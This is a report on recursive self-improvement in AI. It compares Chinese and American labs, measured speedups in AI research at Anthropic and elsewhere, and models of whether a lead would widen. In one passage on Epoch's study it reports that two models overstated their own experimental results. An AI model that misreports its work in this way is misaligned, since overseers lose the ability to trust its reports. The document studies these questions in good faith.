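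By November, leaders at other companies were using the American term. Tang Jie, Zhipu's co-founder, called recursive self-improvement a critical path to AGI but warned that it would create new risks for human oversight, according to Li (2026), in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

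Some of this is marketing. Luo was speaking to policymakers and investors, and talk of self-improvement helps a company raise money. A leaked transcript of a DeepSeek investor meeting in May 2026 is somewhat better evidence, because the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, didn't expect the public to read it. Thompson writes that it shows Liang is devoted to building AGI, but Liang was also speaking to investors.

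Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an American think tank, told Thompson that Chinese companies take AGI and self-improvement more seriously than most people believe, though he considers himself an outlier in thinking so. He also thinks these companies see themselves as fast followers that can leave the hard problems of alignment and security to American labs and borrow the solutions. If he is right, Chinese labs are counting on safety work that American labs may rush because they fear China.

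Chinese companies may also expect less from self-improvement than American ones do. To jacquesthibs, they seem to believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. Someone who expects AI to level off near human ability would see self-improvement as a way to get more research done, and would have little reason to worry about a decisive strategic advantage or human extinction.

Their employees can still feel trapped in the race. In September 2026, Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, published a blog post that spread widely. He writes kernels, small programs that make AI calculations run quickly on chips, and he expected AI to match him within six months to a year. He reasoned that if he slowed down, other companies would build the same models and end his career anyway. He also feared that a few companies would keep the best AI for themselves, and he didn't trust OpenAI or Anthropic to share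 it. The post, which appears in Zhang (2026), *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, is one person's account, but his reasoning resembles that of the Americans who say they can't stop because China won't.

### A frank comparison in Beijing

On January 10, 2026, Zhipu and Tsinghua University held the AGI-Next summit, where leading researchers from several companies compared China with the United States. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* gives an abridged translation.

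Tang Jie told the audience that open-weight releases might make people think China had overtaken America. He thought the gap might be widening, because most of the best American models aren't open. When the moderator asked how likely it was that a Chinese company would lead the world in three to five years, Lin Junyang, then technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, said 20%, and called that very optimistic.

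Lin's main reason was compute. He estimated that the United States had 10 to 100 times as much as China. He also thought American labs put a huge share of their compute into research on the next generation, while Alibaba's team used most of its own to meet delivery commitments. A company in that position can want self-improving AI but have few chips left to pursue it.

Yao Shunyu, who had moved from OpenAI to Tencent, was more hopeful. He thought a Chinese company had a fairly high chance of leading, provided China could make advanced chips and more of its researchers took risks. In his experience, Chinese teams can reproduce a proven idea within months but hesitate over problems that may have no solution, such as getting a model to keep learning after its training. He named OpenAI as the company most likely to produce the next big change in method.

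Yao also thought self-improvement had already begun. He said, for example, that Claude had written 95% of the code for its own project. But he expected gradual change rather than a sudden leap, partly because the examples so far were confined to narrow settings. Lin likewise thought AI progress was linear, even if it feels exponential to the people using it.

Yang Zhilin, Moonshot's chief executive, gave a reason to keep developing AGI anyway, quoting a conversation with his company's Kimi model. The model's answer was that giving up AGI would limit what human civilization could become, and that fear shouldn't stop progress.

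Modesty can be useful at such an event, because a gap with America is a good argument for giving China's AGI industry more money and compute, which the moderator called for in closing. Even so, Lin remarked that speakers on such occasions aren't supposed to pour cold water, which makes his 20% more believable than a boast would have been. The public mood later changed. In August, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, *Beyond the AI race* (2026), an opinion article reposted by the Tsinghua research center CISS, described a growing perception that China was no longer merely catching up.

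### Learning by acting in the physical world

Chinese scientists have long thought about superhuman AI. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes a 2015 article by Huang Tiejun, who later joined the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Huang saw no fundamental barrier to building a machine that surpasses the human brain, and thought people might do it by imitating the brain physically or in software.

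Qian finds that many Chinese researchers now share a picture of self-improvement that differs from the American one. Instead of AI writing the code for better AI, they imagine AI that learns by acting in the physical world. She calls this the "embodied closed loop", and Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, has described it from start to finish:

1. **Perceive.** A model takes in images and sound as well as text. Researchers call such a model multimodal. They argue that language alone doesn't tell an AI enough about its surroundings.
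2. **Predict.** A world model predicts how the surroundings will change if the AI does something, such as whether a cup will tip over if a robot pushes it. A reasoning model plans by working through steps in words, while a world model simulates the physical result.
3. **Act.** A robot carries out the plan. Researchers call AI with a body "embodied". Zhang Bo, a Tsinghua scientist who began working on this in the 1980s, argues that real intelligence appears only when a system can perceive the world, act on it and absorb the results.
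4. **Learn.** What happened becomes a training signal. If the cup fell when the model expected it to stay upright, training adjusts the model, and the robot tries again.

Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, thinks the last two steps are necessary because existing data, however plentiful, contains only what people have already expressed, while a robot can discover things nobody has written down. He expects AI eventually to use what it learns this way to build its own training infrastructure and improve its own design.

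Only that last stage would count as recursive self-improvement. A robot that gets better at pouring tea hasn't become better at building AI. What the AI learned from the world would also have to help it improve the way it learns. Nobody has done this yet, although companies and local governments are assembling the parts. Alibaba and Ant Group have released models for controlling robots, and local governments pay for training centers where hundreds of robots practice everyday tasks, sometimes operated by people.

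China's shortage of chips makes this approach attractive. Chips are the most important input if the way to AGI is to automate coding and run huge numbers of experiments. China's factories would become an advantage if robots and the data they collect matter more. A robot that attempts a task every ten seconds makes 3,600 attempts in a ten-hour day, and a thousand robots make 3.6 million. A country that can build another thousand robots cheaply can double that number. The slower pace of this approach also gives China time to improve its chips. Qian suspects that the shortage, Beijing's emphasis on practical uses and the scientists' sincere beliefs have reinforced one another.

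But robots don't end the chip shortage, because developers still need chips to train models on everything the robots record. Robots also work in real time, while software can run many short experiments in the time a robot takes to pick up a cup. If AI that writes code can improve itself quickly, a country that relied on robots could fall far behind before its own AI had gone through many rounds of improvement. The embodied approach is a good bet mainly if intelligence depends on physical experience, which nobody has shown.

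Not all Chinese labs are making that bet. Qian notes that DeepSeek has shown no clear interest in robots, and that Zhipu treats coding agents as central even though its chief executive describes the loop enthusiastically. Andrew Yao, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, considers embodied AI crucial but expects large models to remain the foundation.

### Self-improvement under another name

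AI that writes good code saves money, so a lab has reason to automate its own work whatever it believes about AGI or self-improvement. Qian therefore warns that Chinese labs may build what Americans would recognize as early forms of recursive self-improvement without using that term.

Qian gives two examples. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed lab, fed records of its agents' work back into training and described the project in terms of the government's AI+ targets. MiniMax, which other Chinese companies see as purely commercial, reported in February 2026 that AI was writing most of its new code. Neither used the Chinese term for recursive self-improvement. Qian doesn't think they were hiding anything. But state-backed labs do interpret AI+ broadly to justify research aimed at AGI, so a project that looks like routine industrial policy may be more ambitious than its title suggests.

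An analyst who searches Chinese documents for American vocabulary could miss this work, though this may be less of a problem now that Tang and others use the term openly. Thompson also mentions a growing number of Chinese papers on "L5" AI, which would govern its own improvement without people. But an analyst could read too much into Chinese vocabulary, since a speech about self-evolution may describe only a good coding assistant.

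### Is Beijing curious or quietly committed?

Qian sums up the government's position as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning that the government is interested in AGI but hasn't built its plans around it. Some prominent Chinese figures would agree, including Gong Ke, who heads a state institute for AI strategy and thinks bringing AI to everyone matters more to China than pursuing AGI. Even Beijing's support for robots can be explained without AGI, since China has a low birth rate and will need machines to do the work of a shrinking labor force.

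There is little evidence for the alternative, that Beijing has already decided to pursue self-improving AI and prefers not to advertise it. Supporters of this reading can point to the new wording in the Five-Year Plan, the Politburo briefing and the state money behind some of the labs. But Chorzempa's claim is about companies, and Qian describes scientists persuading officials from below rather than a secret national project.

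Official language fits both readings, so decisions about money, chips and secrecy would be more revealing:

| What to watch | If Beijing is curious | If Beijing is quietly committed |
|---|---|---|
| Use of scarce chips | Companies spend most of them on serving customers | Officials direct many of them to research at a few labs |
| Purchases of foreign chips | Beijing restricts them to help Chinese chipmakers | Beijing lets the leading labs buy whatever they can |
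| Targets for officials | Wider use of AI across the economy | Progress in automating AI research as well |
| Release of models | Companies keep publishing their best ones | The best ones stay inside the labs |

The public evidence so far mostly fits the first reading. Lin said in January that his team had little compute to spare for research, Moonshot released Kimi K3 with open weights, and Beijing has made companies seek approval before buying Nvidia chips. But each fact has another possible explanation. Lin spoke for one company, and a lab can publish one model while keeping a better one. A government committed to a long race might also restrict foreign chips now so that Washington couldn't cut off its supply later.

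Beijing could also change its mind. Dean Ball, an American AI policy analyst whom Qian quotes, was relieved in December 2025 that China's government didn't seem convinced about AGI. But he worried that the later it became convinced, the more it would have to spend to catch up, and the more dangerous the steps it might take.

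## How much AI already speeds up AI research

AI now writes most of the new code at several labs in both countries, but their models aren't necessarily improving several times faster. The most thorough outside study so far estimated that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, probably in large part because of AI. There is no comparable public study of a Chinese company.

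### Code, productivity and progress

Three figures about Anthropic from 2026 measure different things, so all three could be right even though they seem to conflict. Its typical engineer was adding 8 times as much code per day as in 2024, its researchers guessed that they were getting 4 times as much done, and its models were improving twice as fast.

The amount or share of code that AI writes is a measure of volume, and some of that code may be longer than necessary or belong to projects nobody would have bothered with before. Staff productivity is how much more useful work each person gets done, including work other than coding. Research progress is how quickly the models improve, which also depends on the company's compute, the quality of its ideas and training time.

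A rule from computing called Amdahl's law explains part of the difference. If AI makes a fraction *p* of the work *s* times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI makes 80 days of the work ten times faster. That work now takes 8 days and the rest still takes 20, so the project takes 28 days and is about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did the 80 days of work instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so it could never be more than five times as fast.

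Writing 80% of a project's code is less than 80% of the work, because coding is only part of the project. If coding took 30 days of a 100-day project and AI wrote all the code ten times faster, the project would still take 73 days, which is about 1.4 times as fast.

The law also assumes that the project stays the same. A lab that can code faster can run experiments it would otherwise have skipped, which may add to the gain, but it may also have to spend longer checking the results. Doing the calculation for a real company requires knowing how its researchers spend their time. Epoch AI, a research group, has made a start by dividing AI research into more than sixty tasks and using its own judgment to rate how far current AI automates each one, from 0 to 5.

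### Anthropic's figures about itself

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that engineers merged into the company's codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. Its leaders have put the share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code.

Anthropic calls the eightfold rise in code per engineer "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa works at METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. In July he calculated that coding agents alone have still more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree. If Claude instead uses twice as many lines as a person for the same job, the eightfold rise is really fourfold. Many Anthropic staff thought Claude's code was still worse than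 human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026.

The fourfold productivity figure comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams. They compared their output when using Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much output with Mythos Preview. In an earlier survey, Anthropic employees had reported a gain of 50%.

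Anthropic thinks the true figure in March was somewhat lower than four. Others are more skeptical. A Redwood Research article is titled *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive, I would radically shorten my timelines*, meaning that the writer would expect very powerful AI much sooner. One worry is that people count low-value work they wouldn't have done without AI. In May, METR had criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and added that people are generally poor at estimating how much AI helps them.

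Estimates also depend on whether people are asked about speed or value. In a separate METR survey on how AI tools had changed people's work, the median respondent reported working three times as fast, but put the increase in the value of the work at only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. For example, someone who writes three reports in the time one used to take hasn't tripled the value of their work if only the first report was needed.

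Anthropic also gave results from tests of Claude, which don't depend on anyone's memory or mood:

- **Making training code faster.** Claude Opus 4 sped up the code for training a small model by about 3 times in May 2025. By April 2026, Mythos Preview managed about 52 times. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times.
- **Running a safety project.** In the study of whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, two researchers spent about a week and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. Claude agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of compute.
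- **Choosing the next step.** Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour, and asked Claude what it would have done. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the model's suggestion 64% of the time for Mythos Preview, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier.

Anthropic acknowledges that the first result is a poor guide to the speed of real training, because the gain depends on how inefficient the original code was. The agents' safety result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. In the third test, Anthropic chose moments when the person had gone wrong. In 127 other moments, when the person had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Claude had become very good at reaching goals that others had set, but good researchers were still better at deciding what to do.

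### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes an investigation by METR that went beyond Anthropic's published figures. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR had the equivalent of two or three people working full-time at the company. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

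One measure of Anthropic's progress is its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. After October 2025, the score rose 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the new pace, Anthropic makes about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

The estimate depends on the method. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from other companies lowered the figure to 1.4. METR suggested that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the tasks also mostly had clear answers, so the doubling may not extend to messier work.

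METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup, but thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI's help alone would have made progress 1.8 times as fast. If the pace rose by a factor of 1.4, the lower estimate, the same share would have made progress about 1.3 times as fast.

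Much of the strongest evidence remains secret. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence its evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic told them it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the removed evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to put it all together.

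In August, Anthropic publicly stated that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

The size of the speedup matters because companies have promised extra precautions once it becomes large enough. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". OpenAI's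 critical threshold is much higher, and reaching it would require the company to halt development until safeguards are in place. One sign of reaching it would be a sustained period in which a generation's worth of model improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

The result surprised some specialists. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's access to unreleased models partly explains the surprise. Mowshowitz writes that someone who saw only the public models could still argue that Anthropic had made a single jump with Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace.

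### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google also has AI write most of its code, but in October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speedup in its progress. Its internal index of model ability had kept rising at a steady rate, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and investment. Wang Lingyi (2026) reports in *递归自我改进：AI 已经走到了哪一步？* ("Recursive self-improvement: how far has AI got?") that AI writes more than 75% of Google's production code, but only 11.9% of proposed code changes go through with little human involvement. People still steer or contribute to the rest, so the lab's experience fits Amdahl's law well.

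In an interview published on November 29, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, The News International reported. He seems to have meant AI helping people build its successors, rather than AI doing so alone. His statement needn't conflict with DeepMind's measured trend, which showed no acceleration. If each advance is harder to find than the last, a lab might need more and more help from AI just to keep up a steady pace. But a manager's impression of what caused a gain is weaker evidence than a measured trend.

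OpenAI has published scores for its models on AI research tasks, but they are hard to interpret. Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026) ("How is AI learning, step by step, to improve itself?") reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9% on OpenAI's "RSI Index", compared with 41.7% for GPT-5.5. The test includes finding faults in research systems, speeding up programs that run on chips, and improving other models. OpenAI hasn't published the full set of tasks or how it weights them, so 57.9% doesn't mean that AI can do 57.9% of AI research.

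### Research without a known answer

Most automated tests reward an agent for reaching a target, such as making a program run faster. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that researchers often have to work out what the target should be, so success on such tests has led people to overestimate how close self-improvement is.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested leading agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers, so the agents couldn't have seen the answers in training. They had six days and thousands of dollars of compute, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions. Two papers are a very small sample, and the agents were no newer than July, but the graders knew the problems far better than an ordinary reviewer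 would.

Epoch AI's October study, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, measured a similar failure. It asked models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the human method. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of whether they could have invented it.

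The gain from a training method is measurable, so a vague goal can't explain Epoch's result. The models could run experiments but didn't find a good enough idea. If much of AI progress depends on ideas of this kind, they will limit how much automating the rest can speed up research (Amdahl's law). Anthropic believes that most progress comes from smaller steps, in which researchers make something bigger, see what breaks and fix it. If so, AI could speed up research a great deal without having original ideas.

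### What Chinese labs have shown

The public evidence from China consists mostly of company claims and research prototypes. MiniMax's claim is the closest to Anthropic's. When it released its M2.5 model in February 2026, the company said the model was handling 80% of its new code commits and 30% of its daily internal tasks, according to the blog post *Google Reclaims the AI Race* (2026). A commit is a saved set of changes that can contain one line or thousands, so the figure isn't comparable with Claude's 80% of merged code. MiniMax was also promoting M2.5 as a coding model at the time.

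Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, uses AI agents for more than writing code. According to Huxiu, agents in its AgentX system also help propose changes and compare the new version with the old one online. This loop can improve the company's product, but that doesn't necessarily make the agents better at improving AI.

ASI-Arch, an AI system associated with the Shanghai Innovation Institute, searches for new model architectures, the basic plans by which models process information. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (2025) gives three reasons this work is hard to automate: language models know little about designing architectures, a single coding mistake can ruin the training without being noticed, and the only way to judge a design is to train a model from scratch and test it.

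ASI-Arch repeats the following steps:

1. A "Researcher" program reads summaries of earlier designs, proposes a new one and writes the code for it.
2. Automatic checks reject faulty proposals and send them back with comments.
3. Other programs handle the engineering and analyze the results.
4. The system stores what it has learned for the next round.

It explores many designs, then verifies the promising ones. The loop runs without human involvement, but people chose the problem and built the system that evaluates success.

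ASI-Evolve, which New Atlas' *Self-improving AI model has people talking* attributes to Shanghai Jiao Tong University, covers more of the process. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) describes a cycle of learning, designing, experimenting and analyzing. The researchers applied it to model architecture, training data and training algorithms, and report breakthroughs in all three. To show that it was useful outside AI research, they also used a model design found this way to predict how drugs interact with their targets in the body. They expect scientists to move from carrying out solutions to defining problems, which is close to how Anthropic describes its staff's work.

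Other Chinese researchers are trying to make AI better at programming Chinese chips. In *Import AI 482*, Clark describes AscendGYM, a benchmark from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute that tests how well AI writes kernels for Huawei's Ascend chips. He thinks it will help China develop its own form of self-improvement. If AI can get more computation out of each Huawei chip, Chinese labs can run more experiments despite export controls. But the benchmark only measures how well AI writes kernels, and doesn't show that labs are already benefiting.

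In September 2026, 35 Chinese researchers, including some from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab, published a roadmap called *The Last AI Built by Humans*. The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) summarizes its five levels:

| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out upgrades that people designed |
| 2 | Finds its own weaknesses and decides how to fix them |
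| 3 and 4 | Takes over decisions about what the model learns next and how it adapts after release |
| 5 | Redesigns the process of improvement itself |

The researchers sorted 491 existing papers into these levels. They put 75.4% in the first two and 5.9%, or about 29 papers, in the fifth. The levels describe how much of the process AI controls, but not how well or fast it works. A system that redesigns its own methods would count as Level 5 even if it got slightly better only once. People may still set the goals and veto a release at that level. The roadmap describes sustained gains from one model generation to the next as an unsolved problem. It describes coding as likely to be the clearest way forward because tests quickly show whether a change works.

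### Do improved systems improve faster?

A lab can speed up just by using a better tool, so evidence of recursive improvement has to show that each improved AI system is also better at building the next one.

An eight-day run of AIDE², an automated research system, comes close to a direct test. Working unattended, the system found seven successive improvements to the software that directs its AI model, though the model didn't change. Huxiu reports that the gains carried over to tasks the system hadn't seen, but that nobody had shown that the improved version was better at improving another version. Huxiu had found no other public evidence of this kind of gain by late September.

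Qingsong Wen's 2026 survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, is slightly more positive. Wen concludes that in limited settings, systems have improved how they produce later updates. But existing studies don't show that such improvement reliably accelerates.

Some newer experiments change the model itself. Wang describes one in which a model with 27 billion parameters edited its own parameters and scored 6.6 percentage points higher on math problems it hadn't seen. It kept improving for eight rounds. Smaller models gained nothing or got worse. Wang also cites a study in which checking whether the changes had worked accounted for about 75% to 94% of the cost, so improving a model may remain expensive long after coming up with changes becomes cheap.

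METR's result at Anthropic is the best sign that something similar is happening at full scale, since the company was using better models and improving them faster. But one doubling of the pace doesn't show that each improvement speeds up the next. Stronger evidence would be a further rise in pace as better models took over more of the work, without a matching rise in compute or staff. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

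The writer Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extended the trend in the same data on Anthropic's internal research and concluded that Claude would be leading that research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The forecast assumes that choosing research problems will become automated as smoothly as writing code did, which the open-ended tests give reason to doubt.

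In June, Anthropic noted that Mythos Preview could work on tasks that take people at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tests could measure. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities needed for AI research were getting harder to measure as they grew.

### What is known about each country

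American labs have provided much more evidence about their progress than Chinese labs have, but the results differ between companies. Anthropic appears to have roughly doubled its pace, while DeepMind's own measurements show no change. The difference could reflect how the two companies work or how they measure progress.

In China, researchers have published systems that automate parts of model design, and companies report using AI heavily for coding. Labs in both countries are therefore working on self-improvement, but this evidence doesn't show whether any leading Chinese lab is improving its models faster as a result. A search for better designs that succeeds with small models may need far more compute at the frontier.

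Labs in both countries also have unpublished work. METR's estimate for Anthropic rose when it included models the public couldn't use, so judging Chinese labs by their releases could underestimate them too. But a company raising money has reason to exaggerate how much its AI is improving itself. An independent team with the kind of access METR had could learn a great deal about DeepSeek or Alibaba in eleven weeks. Without such a review, the evidence supports a measured acceleration at one American company, and the pace of self-improvement in China remains unknown.

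## Whether self-improvement would widen or close a lead

Suppose AI comes to do nearly all AI research in both countries, and American labs reach that point a few months before Chinese ones. People who favor racing assume that this small lead would then become a large one, and Ord also thinks self-improvement would widen the capability gap between the leading AI and a rival a few months behind. But even if the rival stays six months behind, the capability gap could grow, shrink or hold steady, depending on whether AI gets better at research faster than research gets harder.

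### Two countries on the same curve

Let *A* be the level of a country's AI software, meaning its algorithms, data and training methods but not its chips. When *A* doubles, the same chips can do twice as much AI research. Once AI does all the research, a simple equation for the speed of progress is

d*A*/d*t* = *k* × *A*^(1 + *d*)

The number *k* sets the initial pace. If the exponent *d* is zero, software improves by the same percentage every year. If *d* is positive, progress speeds up, and if it is negative, progress slows down.

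If *k* is 1 per year, the starting level is 1, and the follower goes through the same stages as the leader six months later, then *A* = *e*^*t* for the leader when *d* is zero and *A* = (1 − *dt*)^(−1/*d*) otherwise. With *d* = 0.5, the leader's software reaches 16 after a year and a half. The follower's is then at 4, the leader's level six months earlier, so the leader is 4 times ahead.

| Years since the leader started | Leader's advantage, *d* = −0.5 | *d* = 0 | *d* = 0.5 |
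|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.56 times | 1.65 times | 1.78 times |
| 1 | 1.44 | 1.65 | 2.25 |
| 1.5 | 1.36 | 1.65 | 4 |
| 1.8 | 1.33 | 1.65 | 12 |
| 5.5 | 1.15 | 1.65 | (model has failed) |

The follower is six months behind throughout the table, and only the amount the leader achieves in six months changes. With *d* = 0.5, *A* becomes infinite after two years. That can't happen, so something the model leaves out must slow the growth before then.

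A ratio is the natural measure of the lead if *A* represents how many AI researchers a country's chips can support, but other measures can give a different answer. With *d* = −0.5, the ratio of the two levels falls from 1.56 to 1.15, while the difference between them rises from 0.56 to 1.81. Ord describes the same problem in chess, where programs have improved roughly linearly in rating points but exponentially in their odds of beating a given player.

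### What the research suggests about *d*

The exponent is *d* = *λ* − *β*, where *λ* measures how much faster progress becomes when research labor doubles and *β* measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The ratio *λ*/*β* is *r*, the returns to research effort. Since *d* = *λ*(1 − 1/*r*), *d* is positive exactly when *r* is above 1, but its size also depends on *λ*.

The best-known estimates of *r* come from Forethought, a research group. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) compared how fast AI software had improved with how fast the number of researchers had grown. They concluded that software had probably improved faster, which would put *r* above 1. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) put *r* between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2.

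They started from an *r* of 1.4, an estimate for computer vision. They raised it to about 4 because more efficient training also produces more capable models and techniques applied after the main training run add to the gains. Then they lowered it to 1.2, mainly because compute stays fixed in their scenario and they expect returns to worsen as software approaches its limits. These adjustments are judgments, and the result is sensitive to them. Without the increase for techniques applied after the main training run, *r* would be about 0.8 and the leader's advantage would shrink.

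At Davidson and Houlden's median values, *d* is only about 0.05. At that value, the leader's advantage in the model above would rise from 1.66 times after six months to 1.93 times after five years. Their range for *d* runs from about −0.9 to about 0.43, so the explosive case in the table is slightly above it.

In September 2026, Chan and colleagues used more favorable figures. They averaged Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three subfields and got a *d* of 0.39, which means each doubling of software would take 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, as they assume, a six-month lead starts as an advantage of about 2.6 times and grows to about 35 times after 17 months.

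But for two of the three subfields, the 90% credible interval for *r* extends well below 1. The averages also imply a *λ* of 1.4, meaning that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace. Economists usually assume that *λ* is at most 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work. If *λ* were 1 and *r* stayed the same, *d* would be 0.28.

A lead can also widen without any lasting acceleration. Davidson and Houlden expect software progress to become about 8 times as fast when AI first takes over all the research, with a range of 2 to 32. By their estimate, software now doubles every three months, so a six-month lead amounts to two doublings, or a factor of 4. At 8 times the pace, it would amount to 16 doublings, or a factor of about 65,000. At twice the pace, the low end of their range, the factor would be 16. The leader would gain this advantage during the six months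 before the follower automated its own research, and would keep it for as long as both continued at the new pace.

All these figures are for a future in which AI does the research without people. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough estimate for today's partly automated research. For progress to keep accelerating even if staff and compute stopped growing, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between early 2025 and mid-2026. If its staff became four times as productive over that period, the gain was about 9% per point. That would put *d* below zero for now, and the fourfold figure is probably too high. But Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising.

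This is compatible with the faster pace METR measured at Anthropic, because the company's compute and staff were also growing. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* argues more generally that progress can be fast without being self-reinforcing, and can become self-reinforcing before anyone sees it accelerate.

### If experiments need compute

Researchers test most ideas by training models, and AI researchers would have to do the same. Davidson and Houlden allow for this by giving labor a weight *α* and compute a weight of 1 − *α*. With compute fixed, *d* becomes *αλ* − *β*. Their median estimates correspond to *λ* = 0.6 and *β* = 0.25:

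- If only labor mattered (*α* = 1), *d* would be 0.35.
- If labor and compute mattered equally, as they assume, *d* is 0.05.
- If compute had twice the weight of labor, *d* would be −0.05.

Using figures from AI companies, Ho and Whitfill (2025) find in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the last of these weightings cuts the returns to research about threefold, to below 1. The same small lead could therefore widen or narrow depending on a weight that nobody has measured well.

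The evidence is mixed on how much AI progress depends on compute for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent only 10% of its research compute on final training runs in 2024 and the rest on experiments, which suggests that experiments are very valuable. But AI researchers interviewed for the AI 2027 forecast guessed that they would make progress only 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute. That implies a weight for compute of about 0.2, though the researchers had never experienced such a cut.

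The formula may also overstate the value of AI labor, because it assumes extra researchers can always make up for missing chips. If every useful experiment needs a minimum amount of compute, a company with millions of AI researchers would eventually gain nothing from adding more. An attempt to measure how well labor can replace compute was inconclusive. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already use very small models to predict some results, and AI might get better at this.

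### If one country has more compute

In Ord's version of the equation, compute multiplies the pace of progress by *C*^*λ*. With *λ* = 0.6, ten times as much compute makes progress about four times as fast, so the two countries no longer follow the same curve.

With *d* = 0, the follower needs four years to make the progress that the leader makes in one. Because it started six months late, it reaches the leader's one-year level three and a half years after the leader did, so the lead has grown in both time and capability.

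Unequal compute matters even if research gets much harder. With *d* = −0.5 and equal compute, the leader's initial advantage shrinks toward nothing. If the leader is four times as fast, its advantage rises toward a factor of 16. The tenfold figure is illustrative, though it matches the low end of the range that Alibaba's Lin Junyang gave in January for the American advantage in compute.

### If ideas leak

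In practice, the follower can learn from published papers, departing employees, open-weight models, distillation and theft, although the assumption so far has been that it must discover everything itself.

If every improvement reaches the follower after a fixed delay, the leader's software lead can't be longer than that delay, however weak the follower's own research is. With a six-month delay, the leader in the previous example would stay six months ahead in software instead of three and a half years, despite having ten times the compute.

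The cap limits only how many months ahead the leader is, not how many times ahead. With *d* = 0.5 and a delay of three months, the leader is 5 times ahead after 1.8 years and 36 times ahead after 1.95 years. With a six-month lead, it is 12 times ahead after 1.8 years. The leader also keeps any advantage it has in chips, which lets it run more copies of equally good software.

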